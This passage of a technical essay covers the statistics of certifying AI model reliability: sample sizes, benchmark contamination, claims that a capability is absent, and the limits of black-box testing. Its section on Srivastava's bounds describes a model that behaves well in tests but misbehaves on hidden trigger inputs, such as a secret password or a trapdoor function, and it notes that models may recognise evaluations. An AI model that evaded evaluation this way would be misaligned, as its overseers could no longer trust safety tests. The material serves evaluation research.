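where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of being wrong. The small double-logarithm term is the price of letting the evaluator watch the results come in and decide when to stop. Their bounds assume only that the loss lies between 0 and 1. An evaluator can do better by dividing the inputs into groups within which the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, because a few tests per group are then enough. Their algorithm looks for such groups as it goes along. With GPT-4o on three standard benchmarks it used 20% to 40% fewer test points for the same accuracy. That is a useful saving, but it doesn't turn $1/\varepsilon^2$ into $1/\varepsilon$.

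### Several distributions at once

A bound for uniformly random pairs does not cover a shop that mostly adds prices below 10,000. An evaluator may want guarantees for several known input distributions at once. Wu and colleagues study this problem in the longer part of their paper, where they call each distribution an *environment*. Given $m$ environments $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the evaluator must estimate the model's error rate under each to within $\varepsilon$, and all $m$ estimates must be this accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$.

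In the worst case, tests from one environment give no information about the others. The proof uses $m$ environments, each with a single input, and a model that answers at random. The model's failure probability on each input is either $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$, chosen separately for each input. The evaluator must determine which it is for every input. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests per input, so the total is of order $m/\varepsilon^2$. Testing every environment separately takes only a logarithmic factor more tests. Estimating only the worst environment's error rate is no easier, because any of the $m$ could be the worst.

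(The two factors have different causes. A deterministic model would need only one query per input in this example, so the $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from the model's randomness. The $m$ comes from the fact that the environments share no inputs.)

When environments overlap, they can share tests, which can reduce the total number needed. For each of the adder's 40 input bits, define one environment as the uniform distribution on pairs where that bit is 0, and another as the uniform distribution on pairs where it is 1. Each pair then belongs to 40 of the 80 environments. To estimate all 80 error rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives about 3.2 million tests if each environment has its own, but about 160,000 if they all share one pool of uniformly random pairs.

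Wu and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with the *χ²-divergence*. If the evaluator draws tests from a distribution $q$ but cares about the error rate under $p$, the divergence is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2.$$

$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when $p$ often produces inputs that $q$ rarely does. If $q$ is uniform over all inputs and $p$ is uniform over a share $s$ of them, then $1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=1/s$, which is also the average number of draws from $q$ needed to get an input that $p$ could have produced.

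The *χ²-radius* $V$ of a family of environments is the divergence of the worst-served environment when the evaluator picks the best possible $q$:

$$V=\min_q\ \max_i\ \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q).$$

(Strictly, it is an infimum, since there may be no $q$ that attains it.) The 80 environments above have $V=1$. For $m$ environments that share no inputs, $V=m-1$.

The evaluation protocol draws all its tests from the best $q$ and reweights the results. To estimate the error rate under $p_i$, it counts a failure at input $z$ as $p_i(z)/q(z)$ failures, which corrects for how much more or less often $p_i$ would produce that input. With this *importance weighting*, the estimate for every environment equals the true error rate on average. In the example, a wrong sum counts as two failures in the 40 environments that contain the pair and as none in the other 40.

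A rare input with a huge weight could ruin an ordinary average, so the protocol splits the tests into blocks, averages within each block and reports the median of the averages. With at least $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ tests per block, each average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most 1/8. The median can only be that far off if at least half the blocks are, and this becomes very unlikely with a number of blocks proportional to $\log(m/\delta)$. The total number of tests is of order

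$$\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of environments now appears only inside the logarithm. Wu and colleagues show that this logarithm is unavoidable in general. For any $m$, they give a family of size $m$ for which $V$ is at most 1 and every protocol needs on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

Is the dependence on $V$ unavoidable too? Mostly. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ for evaluators who draw their tests independently from a fixed $q$, and extend it to adaptive ones. But both versions need an overlap condition. Let $S$ be the largest value of $1+\chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$ among the environments. No weight $p_i(z)/q(z)$ may exceed a small constant times $S/\varepsilon$. (For an adaptive evaluator, $q$ is the average distribution of the queries it would make if the model's answers were pure coin tosses.)

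Some condition of this sort seems necessary, because the χ²-divergence can greatly exaggerate the importance of rare inputs. Suppose $p$ agrees closely with $q$ except on a region that has probability 0.001 under $p$ and one in a billion under $q$. The region can change the error rate by at most 0.001, so an evaluator who needs an accuracy of 0.01 can ignore it. But the weights there are a million, which makes the divergence about 1,000. Taken literally, the formula would give roughly a thousand times as many tests as necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest that a truncated version of the radius might close the gap, but they leave the question open.

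The method also extends to infinitely many environments. Suppose each of $k$ input bits is 1 with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, and the evaluator wants the error rate at every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The evaluator first replaces this range with a grid of values spaced $\varepsilon/2k$ apart, so that every distribution in the family is close to one on the grid. For the adder, with $k=40$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the grid has 8,001 distributions. Testing each one separately would be impractical, but they overlap so much that $1+V$ is at most about 8.6.

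In general, the overhead grows only like $\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithms. The distributions differ only in how many 1s they tend to produce. For a given $\theta$, that number usually falls within a band at most on the order of $\sqrt{k}$ wide, and about $\sqrt{k}$ such bands cover the whole range from 0 to $k$. If $q$ spreads its draws over all the bands, they land in each band often enough to give this rate.

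All these results rely on overlap between distributions and assume nothing about the model, so they don't help show that the adder is always right. For that claim, each input is a separate environment. There are then $2^{40}$ environments with no overlap, $1+V$ is $2^{40}$, and the protocol would take more queries than exhaustive testing.

### Certificates for language models

Statistical certificates for language models mostly use the single-distribution method. As *Lumos* (2025) describes it, the evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts, draws $N$ of them independently, counts the $k$ acceptable responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability of an acceptable response. The resulting certificate, such as "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of responses to prompts from this distribution are safe", applies only to the specified distribution.

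*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies the same interval to a single prompt, where the randomness comes from how the model samples its answer. Its algorithm searches for continuations that are likely to be harmful and yields a lower bound on the probability of harm, even when that probability is tiny. This bound can prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but certifying it as safe would need an upper bound. The search also uses the model's internal features, so it is not a black-box test.

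In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small language models on nine school arithmetic word problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to make about 100,000 versions, and took a majority vote over several answers to each question. On one problem, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions would hardly ever show the difference.

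For some pairs of model and template, a million evaluations produced no failures, and Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate. This is higher than three in a million because they use a two-sided 99% interval, which replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln 200$. Fresh answers would have been too expensive, so they drew each vote from a store of 16 to 40 saved answers per question. The bound therefore strictly applies to the saved answers rather than to new runs of the model.

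They also used importance weighting to save tests, but chose $q$ to favour inputs on which the model fails. Their procedure starts with uniform draws and shifts towards parameter values that occur in failures. This usually reduced the number of model runs by a factor of between 1 and 17, and in one case by a factor of 156. The method helps only after the first failure. When a round of sampling finds no failures, the algorithm leaves $q$ unchanged, so for a model with no observed failures the evaluator must still rely on the rule of three. The hidden interval in the adder causes this problem.

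### Claims that a capability is absent

AI developers also use clean records to argue that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. The arithmetic is the same, except that a "failure" is now a trial in which the model shows the dangerous behaviour. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat such a claim as a test of whether the model's success rate at the dangerous task is below a stated threshold. They find that several widely cited negative results had too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims imply. Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient gives the same guarantee with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

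An evaluator who tests 20 capabilities and wants 95% confidence in all the clean results together has to correct for testing many at once. The simplest correction allows each result a twentieth of the 5% chance of error, or 1/400. Since $\ln 400$ is about 6, the rule of three's upper bound on each error rate after $n$ clean tests rises from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

Kaur calculates what error rates public safety benchmarks can miss. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would pass the whole benchmark 59% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. The benchmark is good enough for common kinds of harm, because a model with a true rate of one in a hundred would pass only 0.5% of the time.

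These figures assume independent prompts, but real benchmarks contain many variants of the same few templates. By a standard correction, if prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Counting the wrong unit also gives misleading rates. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Because Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, this figure does not give the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

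*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) documents the same confusion in reported zeros. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task, in its Gemini report. None of these numbers can be used directly as $T$ in the formula. A "0%" reported alone is worse, because it may be rounded and the reader can't tell how many trials produced it.

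For AI agents that carry out long sequences of actions, the evaluator must also decide how a failure in one step affects the whole sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives certificates for such sequences from tests of their stages that found no failures, but only under an explicit model of the loss each failure causes.

A more basic difficulty is that a capability is something a model can do under *some* prompting, whereas sampling measures how often the model does it under the prompts the evaluator used. A better prompt might raise the success rate from zero to 80%, and the rule of three does not bound the success rate on prompts outside the sampled distribution. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities as a fundamental limitation of evaluations.

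Kaur's partial remedy is to try the same elicitation procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Suppose a campaign by a team of experts succeeds with 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success with 10% of incapable ones. A single campaign that reports no success is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the capability as if it has it. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts try. The comparison also assumes that the model under test responds to elicitation as the reference model does, which may not be true if it can detect that it is being evaluated.

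### Models and the procedures that train them

A million fresh tests certify one fixed adder. The certificate does not cover a new version trained by the same method on new data. People often write as though it did, for instance when they test one trained model and conclude that the training method works well.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish evaluating a fitted model from evaluating the procedure that trains it. A fitted model is easy to evaluate on examples held out from training. Evaluating the procedure means bounding its average error rate over random training sets of size $n$, which is much harder. In their setting, the tester can run the procedure as often as they like, on real or invented data, but cannot read its code and has only $N$ real examples.

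Suppose the test must not wrongly approve a procedure with an average error rate of $\tau$ or more, except with probability $\alpha$. In the simplest case, where the procedure always produces perfect models and the worst possible model is always wrong, Luo and Barber's bound on the chance that it passes is, up to a tiny correction,

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{1-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

Suppose training takes 100,000 examples, the tester has a million, and the aim is to show an average error rate below 1% with $\alpha=0.05$. Then $N/n$ is 10, and even a flawless training procedure passes at most 5.5% of the time, barely above the 5% allowed for a bad one. To make a pass likely, the tester needs about 300 separate training sets. This number again follows from the rule of three, but each trial now uses a whole training set.

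To see why, imagine a procedure that returns a perfect model unless its training data include an example of some rare kind, in which case it returns a useless one. If a training set of $n$ examples contains none of the rare kind with probability $1-\tau$, then all $N$ of the tester's examples are free of it with probability $(1-\tau)^{N/n}$. When that happens, the tester sees only perfect models. The tester could make up examples of the rare kind, but Luo and Barber assume infinitely many possible examples, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for will almost certainly never make one.

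Cross-validation, which reuses the same data in many overlapping training sets, cannot get around this bound. Luo and Barber show that a much cruder test is nearly as good as any. It splits the data into separate batches, trains one model on each, and checks each model on a single held-out example.

Knowing that the procedure is *stable*, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes the resulting model's performance, helps only if the procedure is so stable that all its models have nearly the same error rate. Testing one of them then amounts to testing them all. With any weaker degree of stability, the bound is the same as with none. Finding out whether a procedure is stable also takes a lot of data or computation. Luo and Barber (2024) prove similar limits on testing for stability in a companion paper, *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, this time including cases where the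 set of possible examples is finite and training runs are limited. They conclude that when data are scarce, exhaustive search is essentially the only test of stability that is valid for every procedure.

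## When the hidden error rate can be large

The million queries in the proof of Theorem 3.10 have to miss all the errors, and nobody knows the queries in advance, so the errors can affect only about one input in four million. This limit does not apply once the model's maker has seen the tests, because the model can then be wrong on every untested input. It also does not apply when the tests are fresh but people use the model on different kinds of input from those tested.

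### Tests the model has already seen

Suppose a public benchmark consists of a million random sums of two 20-bit numbers, and a model stores them in a table with their answers. The table takes less than eight megabytes. The model looks up every pair it receives and answers 0 if the pair isn't in the table. It scores 100% on the benchmark, and its error rate on uniformly random pairs is above 99.9999%.

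Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, studies what an evaluator can still learn from tests like these. He describes a game between a learner and an evaluator. Both receive the same $n$ inputs, drawn independently from a distribution $D$, together with the correct answers. The learner then produces any model at all, using the sample and whatever else she knows. The evaluator sees the model's outputs on those $n$ inputs and nothing more, and has to estimate its error rate on new inputs from $D$. Let $e(n)$ be a bound on how far the estimate can be off, in either direction, when the learner picks the worst model for each sample and we average over samples. Talwar calls the error rate *evaluable* if some evaluator can make $e(n)$ shrink to zero as $n$ grows. (His definition also covers other scores that are averages over inputs, such as the rate of false positives.)

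Theorem 9 shows when this is hopeless. Let $U$ be the set of inputs in the sample, and take two models that are both right on all of $U$. Outside $U$, one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees the same outputs from both and must give both the same estimate, but their error rates are 0 and $\Pr(x\notin U)$. A single estimate can be within $e(n)$ of both, on average, only if

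$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(x\notin U)\big]\ \le\ 2\,e(n).$$

So accurate evaluation requires some set of at most $n$ inputs to carry nearly all the probability.

The matching-transcript argument applies again, but here the learner has seen the tests, so the failure set can contain every untested input. The theorem holds even if the evaluator knows $D$ and every correct answer in advance, because the evaluator still hasn't seen the model's output on any input that the learner didn't know about. For the adder, a million sampled pairs leave more than 99.9999% of the probability uncovered, so $e(n)$ is at least 0.4999995. An evaluator who ignores the results and always reports an error rate of 50% does practically as well as possible.

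### Amenable distributions

Let $a_t$ be the probability that remains after we set aside a distribution's $t$ most likely inputs. Talwar calls the distribution *amenable* if $a_t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. Every distribution on a finite set meets this definition, even the uniform one on the adder's pairs, because setting aside all $2^{40}$ pairs leaves nothing. Only distributions that aren't discrete fail it, such as the uniform distribution on the real numbers between 0 and 1. In practice, the important thing is how quickly $a_t$ falls.

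The share of word occurrences outside the most common words falls quickly as the set of common words grows. Talwar cites an analysis of 4.2 billion word occurrences on Reddit, with 3.46 million distinct words. The table compares the share of occurrences outside the most common words with the share of uniformly random 20-bit pairs outside any set of the same size.

| Inputs set aside | Word occurrences left | Random pairs left |
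|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 25% | 99.9999999% |
| 10,000 | about 7% | 99.999999% |
| 100,000 | about 1% | 99.99999% |

An evaluator could therefore learn a lot about a text-to-speech system by checking a moderate number of words, even if its maker had trained it on exactly those words.

Talwar's example is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Users often ask the same questions, such as how much a monthly pass costs. These questions and their answers probably appear many times in the training data, but this doesn't matter to the passenger, who only needs the right price. Removing such questions from the test to avoid contamination would make the test worse, because it would no longer measure what the chatbot mostly does. Memorization is a problem only when the memorized cases are a small part of what people will ask.

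Talwar uses a *pessimistic* evaluator for amenable distributions. It splits the old sample in two and records the model's outputs on the inputs in the first part. For each input in the second part, it counts the model's actual result if the input also occurred in the first part, and a failure otherwise. The estimate is the average over the second part.

Suppose 200 questions make up 95% of what passengers ask, and the chatbot answers all of them correctly. If the first part of the sample contains just those 200 questions, the evaluator reports an error rate of about 5%, and the true rate is between 0 and 5%. If the same evaluator gets a million old sums, split into halves, there is about an 80% chance that no pair occurs in both halves. When that happens, it reports an error rate of 100% for both a perfect adder and the lookup table, which is a valid but uninformative upper bound.

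Theorem 3 makes the positive result precise. Suppose $k$ inputs carry all but a share $\gamma$ of the probability, and there are $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible answers. Then

$$n=\frac{k\ln(k/\eta)}{\alpha}+\frac{2\big(k\,|\mathcal{Y}|\ln(1+1/\alpha)+\ln(2/\eta)\big)}{\alpha^2}$$

examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within $3\alpha+\gamma$, except with probability $2\eta$. The first term makes it likely that the sample contains nearly all the common inputs. The second makes the observed frequencies accurate enough. If every question has a single correct answer, the factor $|\mathcal{Y}|$ drops out.

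The price for using old tests is high. For the chatbot, with $k=200$, $\gamma=0.05$, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\eta=0.025$, the single-answer version of the formula gives about four million examples for an accuracy of 11 percentage points. About 150 fresh tests would achieve the same. Up to logarithms, the number grows like $k/\alpha^2$ instead of $1/\alpha^2$, and Talwar shows that the extra factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The learner can place her errors on questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in reality, so the evaluator needs good estimates of all the frequencies together. (Four million examples is less daunting than it sounds if the agency keeps logs. Someone has to check the answers to 200 questions, and the rest is counting how often people ask them.)

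Theorem 8 removes Theorem 3's requirement that the evaluator know the distribution is concentrated. The evaluator ranks inputs by how often they occur in one batch of examples, and uses another batch to measure how much probability lies outside the top $k$. It does this for every $k$, computes the resulting upper and lower bounds, and reports the tightest. These bounds are valid for any distribution, except with a small probability chosen in advance. They are close together when a few inputs dominate, but nearly vacuous for the adder.

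Theorems 3 and 9 together show that evaluation on old tests works if and only if the distribution is amenable. Talwar acknowledges that the weak point is how adversarial the learner is, since nobody sets out to build a model that is right on a benchmark and wrong on everything else. He leaves open whether a reasonable, checkable restriction on the learner would help.

The result is also harder to apply to open-ended chat than to bus fares. Talwar mentions a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, but two prompts for the same task are still different inputs, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. Treating them as a single input requires an assumption about the model. If the evaluator may also query the model on new inputs whose answers nobody has worked out, they can use self-correctors to do more on tasks with suitable internal relations.

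### What comparisons with fresh tests have found

Most evidence on how much real models depend on having seen the tests comes from comparing their scores on public questions with their scores on similar new ones, and new mathematics competitions are a convenient source of these. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) uses the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest whose 2025 edition had 30 questions. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's conventional language model, answered 40% of the questions from 1983 to 2024 correctly, but 1% of the 2025 questions. Scores for models trained to reason at length before answering fell by 7% to 30%, with OpenAI's o1 losing the least. *MathArena* (2025) compares the 2025 questions with those from 2024 alone and finds that many models did better on the older set, often by 10% to 20%.

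A score on 30 questions is imprecise. If a model would solve half of all such questions, its score on a random set of 30 has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Exams also differ in difficulty. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on problems from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this gap, because all the models in the paper did better on older problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the effect was mixed or reversed in two other competitions. New exams can also contain familiar questions. *MathArena* reports that eight of the AIME 2025 problems were already online in a similar form.

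The best-studied case in programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. OpenAI reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. According to The Decoder, these models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a finding that models reproduce the benchmark's fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere.

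These findings show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much their scores depend on it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by removing suspect problems. The tool first checks whether a model can complete rare, hard-to-guess snippets from a project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the official fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Without the problems that meet both conditions, the success rates of the ten best submissions fell by 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. The largest drop was from 70.4% to 62.1%.

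Some of that drop occurs because the remaining problems are harder, not because of contamination. Problems rated as one to four hours' work make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of what is left. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulty reduces the largest drop from 11.8% to about 7.5%. On a second benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, the largest drop was 55.9%, but that figure comes from a model that solved four of the 58 remaining problems. The drop on SWE-bench Verified has shrunk over time, from 42.5% for the best submission using GPT-4, from 2023, to 5.2% for the least affected submission from 2025.

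An easier check is to reword the public questions and see whether the score falls. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did this for five open models on 200 school arithmetic problems and 200 science questions, and found no advantage for the published wording that pointed to contamination. They then tested the check by deliberately training four models on some of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording, compared with questions that had not leaked, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so the check detects only the difference of about six points. They estimate that it misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against contamination, because a model that has learned the answer to a question doesn't need to see the original wording.

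*GIM* (2026) has a public and a private set of questions, and ability estimates from the two sets have a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, with no clear outliers. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds uneven contamination, the kind that could change a ranking, in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. These results are somewhat reassuring for people who only want to know which of two models is better, but they don't help with the adder, where the question is how often one particular model is wrong.

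Real models generally seem to be far from the lookup table. Llama's fall from 40% to 1% comes closest, although the older exams may also have been easier for it for other reasons. Most of the other gaps are large enough to undermine a precise claim about an error rate, but too small to suggest that the model fails on nearly everything new.

### When use differs from testing

Fresh tests solve the problem of memorization, but their guarantee covers only the distribution they are drawn from. Suppose an adder is wrong whenever both numbers are below 300. There are 90,000 such pairs, about one in 12 million of all possible pairs, so a million uniformly random tests will miss all of them about 92% of the time. If a café uses this adder in its till, and nine out of ten additions there involve two prices below 300 pence, the till will get those nine out of ten wrong.

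*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives bounds for this situation. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on a set of *trigger* inputs. The triggers have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and a larger probability $\delta$ in deployment. (Earlier sections used these letters for accuracy and confidence.) $L$ is the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

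Consider first a *passive* evaluator, who draws $m$ independent inputs from the test distribution. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none is a trigger, and the two models then produce the same transcript. Their average losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least $\delta L/2$. If each model is equally likely and the transcripts match, the evaluator ends up on the wrong side half the time. For at least one of the models, the expected error of the estimate is therefore at least

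$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

(The true bound is twice as large. When the transcripts match, the errors for the two models add up to at least $\delta L$ whatever the estimate is, so their average is at least $\delta L/2$.)

For the café, $\delta=0.9$, $L=1$ and $m$ is a million, which gives $0.225\times0.92$, or about 0.21. No matter how the evaluator analyses a million random sums, the estimate of the till's error rate will be off by at least about 21 percentage points on average, either for the perfect adder or for the faulty one. More tests eventually help, at the rate given by the rule of three.

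Of course, anyone testing an adder by hand would start with something like 1 + 1 and find this fault immediately. Srivastava's second bound is for such adaptive evaluators, who can query any input they like. To defeat them, he scatters the triggers. A random hash function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below $\varepsilon$. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of any $m$ different inputs are independent. Earlier answers then give no hint about where the next trigger is, and every new query hits one with probability $\varepsilon$. All $m$ queries together hit one with probability at most $m\varepsilon$. The resulting lower bound on the expected error is

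$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}\,(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is far weaker than the passive one because it has $\varepsilon$ where the passive one has $\delta$. The hash function scatters triggers independently of how people will use the model, so inputs that are common in deployment are no more likely to be triggers than any others. On average, triggers therefore make up a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs as well. With a million queries, the bound is largest when $\varepsilon$ is one in two million, where it is only about one in 16 million. This is the same order of magnitude as the rates in Theorem 3.10. An evaluator who can query anything runs a substantial risk of missing a large deployment error rate only if the triggers are concentrated among the inputs the model will receive in deployment and the evaluator doesn't know which inputs those are.

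Srivastava shows that this can happen when deployment has *privileged information*. His construction uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two halves and is a trigger if applying the function to the second half gives the first. Random inputs are almost never triggers. The deployment environment has the key, so it can produce a matching second half for any first half, which makes every input in use a trigger. The evaluator doesn't have the key and can't compute the function, so it has practically no chance of finding a trigger. Since the evaluator can't compute the function at all, a plain password would seem to work just as well. The model would misbehave when a prompt contains a long secret string, and the company's software would add that string to every prompt.

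Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and its February 2026 listing shows one version and no journal or conference. It has some flaws. The listed abstract gives the adaptive bound as $\delta L/16$, although Srivastava explains in the paper why the hash construction can't produce a bound in $\delta$. The abstract requires deployment inputs to come from a sufficiently large domain. The theorem in the paper needs this condition but omits it. If the café sold only ten items, the evaluator could test every pair of prices and know the till's error rate exactly. The proof of a later theorem still contains the remark "Actually, take a cleaner route". These flaws don't affect the passive bound, because its proof is short and easy to check. Srivastava says that his models are worst cases and that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

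The practical remedy is to test on inputs close to those in actual use. If the test and deployment distributions give every set of inputs probabilities within $\tau$ of each other, the model's error rates under the two differ by at most $\tau$. An evaluator who samples from last month's receipts would find the café's problem within the first few sums. This is harder for language models, because they can sometimes recognize a test. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* points out that alignment evaluations are reassuring only to the extent that a model can't reliably tell them from deployment.

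## Assumptions about the model that make tests conclusive

Fresh tests can show that the adder is rarely wrong, but showing that it is never wrong requires some prior knowledge of how it could fail. Suppose the evaluator knows that the failure set, if not empty, belongs to a certain collection. Passing a set of tests then proves that the adder is perfect exactly when the tests include at least one member of every failure set in the collection. Mathematicians call such a set of tests a *hitting set*.

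If the tests hit every failure set in the collection, an imperfect model gives at least one wrong answer. If they miss a set, a model that fails on exactly that set will pass. By the matching-transcript argument, when a deterministic evaluator chooses queries adaptively, the queries put to a perfect model must also form a hitting set.

If the adder's failures always come in runs of at least 274,877 consecutive inputs, in the numbering used to prove Theorem 3.10, then the all-knowing teacher's 4,000,013 evenly spaced examples include an input from every possible run. An evaluator who can do only a million tests can space them 1,099,511 inputs apart, which is enough if every run is at least that long.

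A stronger assumption can make testing trivial. If failure on one input implied failure on every larger one, an adder with any errors would fail on the largest input, 1,048,575 + 1,048,575. Passing that one test would therefore show that the adder has no errors.

Passing every test is no evidence that either assumption is true. An adder with no errors satisfies both, so correct answers are always consistent with them, even if the adder fails on one isolated pair that nobody tested. Only a wrong answer can show that an assumption is false, for instance a wrong sum with correct sums on both sides. Evidence for an assumption therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as how the model was built or how similar models have failed.

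Neither assumption is very plausible for a language model that reads decimal digits. The numbers 699,999 and 700,000 are consecutive but differ in every digit. The number 1,048,575 is one less than a power of two, so it appears often in writing about computers, and a model might have memorized its double and still fail on less common numbers.

### Minimum disagreement

Random tests need a different measure. Let $d$ be the smallest share of inputs on which any wrong model in the class differs from the correct answers. This is the class's *minimum disagreement*. As in the earlier calculation for fresh tests, a wrong model passes $T$ independent, uniformly random tests with probability at most

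$$(1-d)^T\ \le\ e^{-dT}.$$

Running $\ln(1/\eta)/d$ fresh tests is enough to make this probability at most $\eta$. The number of models in the class doesn't affect how many tests are needed, because only one model is under test. It matters only if the evaluator wants a hitting set, which is a fixed list of tests that catches every wrong model. If there are $N$ wrong models, the chance that $T$ random tests miss at least one of them is at most $Ne^{-dT}$. This bound is below 1 when $T$ exceeds $\ln(N)/d$, so some list of $T$ tests must be a hitting set.

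Wu and colleagues give one positive example, the parity functions mentioned earlier, which equal 1 when an odd number of selected bits are 1. Suppose the adder's failure indicator must be one of these. If it selects at least one bit, flipping a selected bit always changes its value, so the inputs divide into pairs with one failure in each. The minimum disagreement is therefore 1/2, and 20 fresh tests miss a wrong model with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A fixed list that never misses a wrong model needs 40 tests, for example the 40 inputs that contain a single 1.

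### Restricting the model or its failures

An evaluator can make assumptions about the model itself or only about its failure indicator. The choice makes no difference for parity functions. If the model and the correct answer are both parity functions, the model is wrong exactly when an odd number of the bits that only one of them uses are 1, so the failure indicator is also a parity function.

The two restrictions differ for circuits. A model with $s$ gates has a failure indicator with roughly $s+300$ gates, because a circuit can run the model beside a correct adder and compare the two sums. But a small failure indicator doesn't imply a small model. A perfect model with a trillion parameters has a failure indicator that is always 0, which needs almost no gates.

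Some restrictions make sense for a model's failures but not for its outputs. The leading digit of the sum of two 20-bit numbers depends on all 40 input bits, so a model that ignores any of them cannot be a perfect adder. But an imperfect model's failures might depend on only a few bits, for example if it failed exactly when both numbers were odd.

Restrictions on the model can follow from its design, so they are usually easier to justify than restrictions on its failures, which require a theory of how the model goes wrong.

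### From polynomials to circuits

Suppose the model takes $a$ and $b$ as numbers and returns a polynomial in them of total degree at most $D$, where $D \geq 1$. The difference between this polynomial and $a+b$ is also a polynomial of degree at most $D$. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if this difference is not the zero polynomial, it is zero on at most a fraction $D/2^{20}$ of the pairs of 20-bit numbers.

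To prove the bound for two variables, let $i$ be the highest exponent of $a$ in the difference. The coefficient of $a^i$ is a nonzero polynomial in $b$ of degree at most $D-i$, so it is zero for at most $D-i$ values of $b$. For every other $b$, the difference is a polynomial of degree $i$ in $a$, with at most $i$ roots. The share of input pairs where the difference is zero is therefore at most $(D-i)/2^{20}+i/2^{20}=D/2^{20}$.

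A neural network with ten layers whose only non-linear step is squaring computes a polynomial of degree at most $2^{10}$. If the network is wrong anywhere, it is wrong on all but at most one in 1,024 pairs, so the probability that two fresh tests both miss the error is at most one in a million. A list of tests fixed in advance needs 525,825 tests, one for each coefficient. The hidden interval of errors could not occur in such a network, because a polynomial that differs from $a+b$ but agrees with it on so many pairs must have a degree above a million.

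The designer of the network knows that this assumption holds, but such knowledge is rare. The guarantee no longer holds if the network rounds its output to a whole number. The term $(a/2^{20})^{1024}$ is below one half unless $a$ is within 0.07% of its maximum, so rounding would hide it on nearly every input. Language models don't satisfy the assumption, because they read digits as text and use other non-linear steps.

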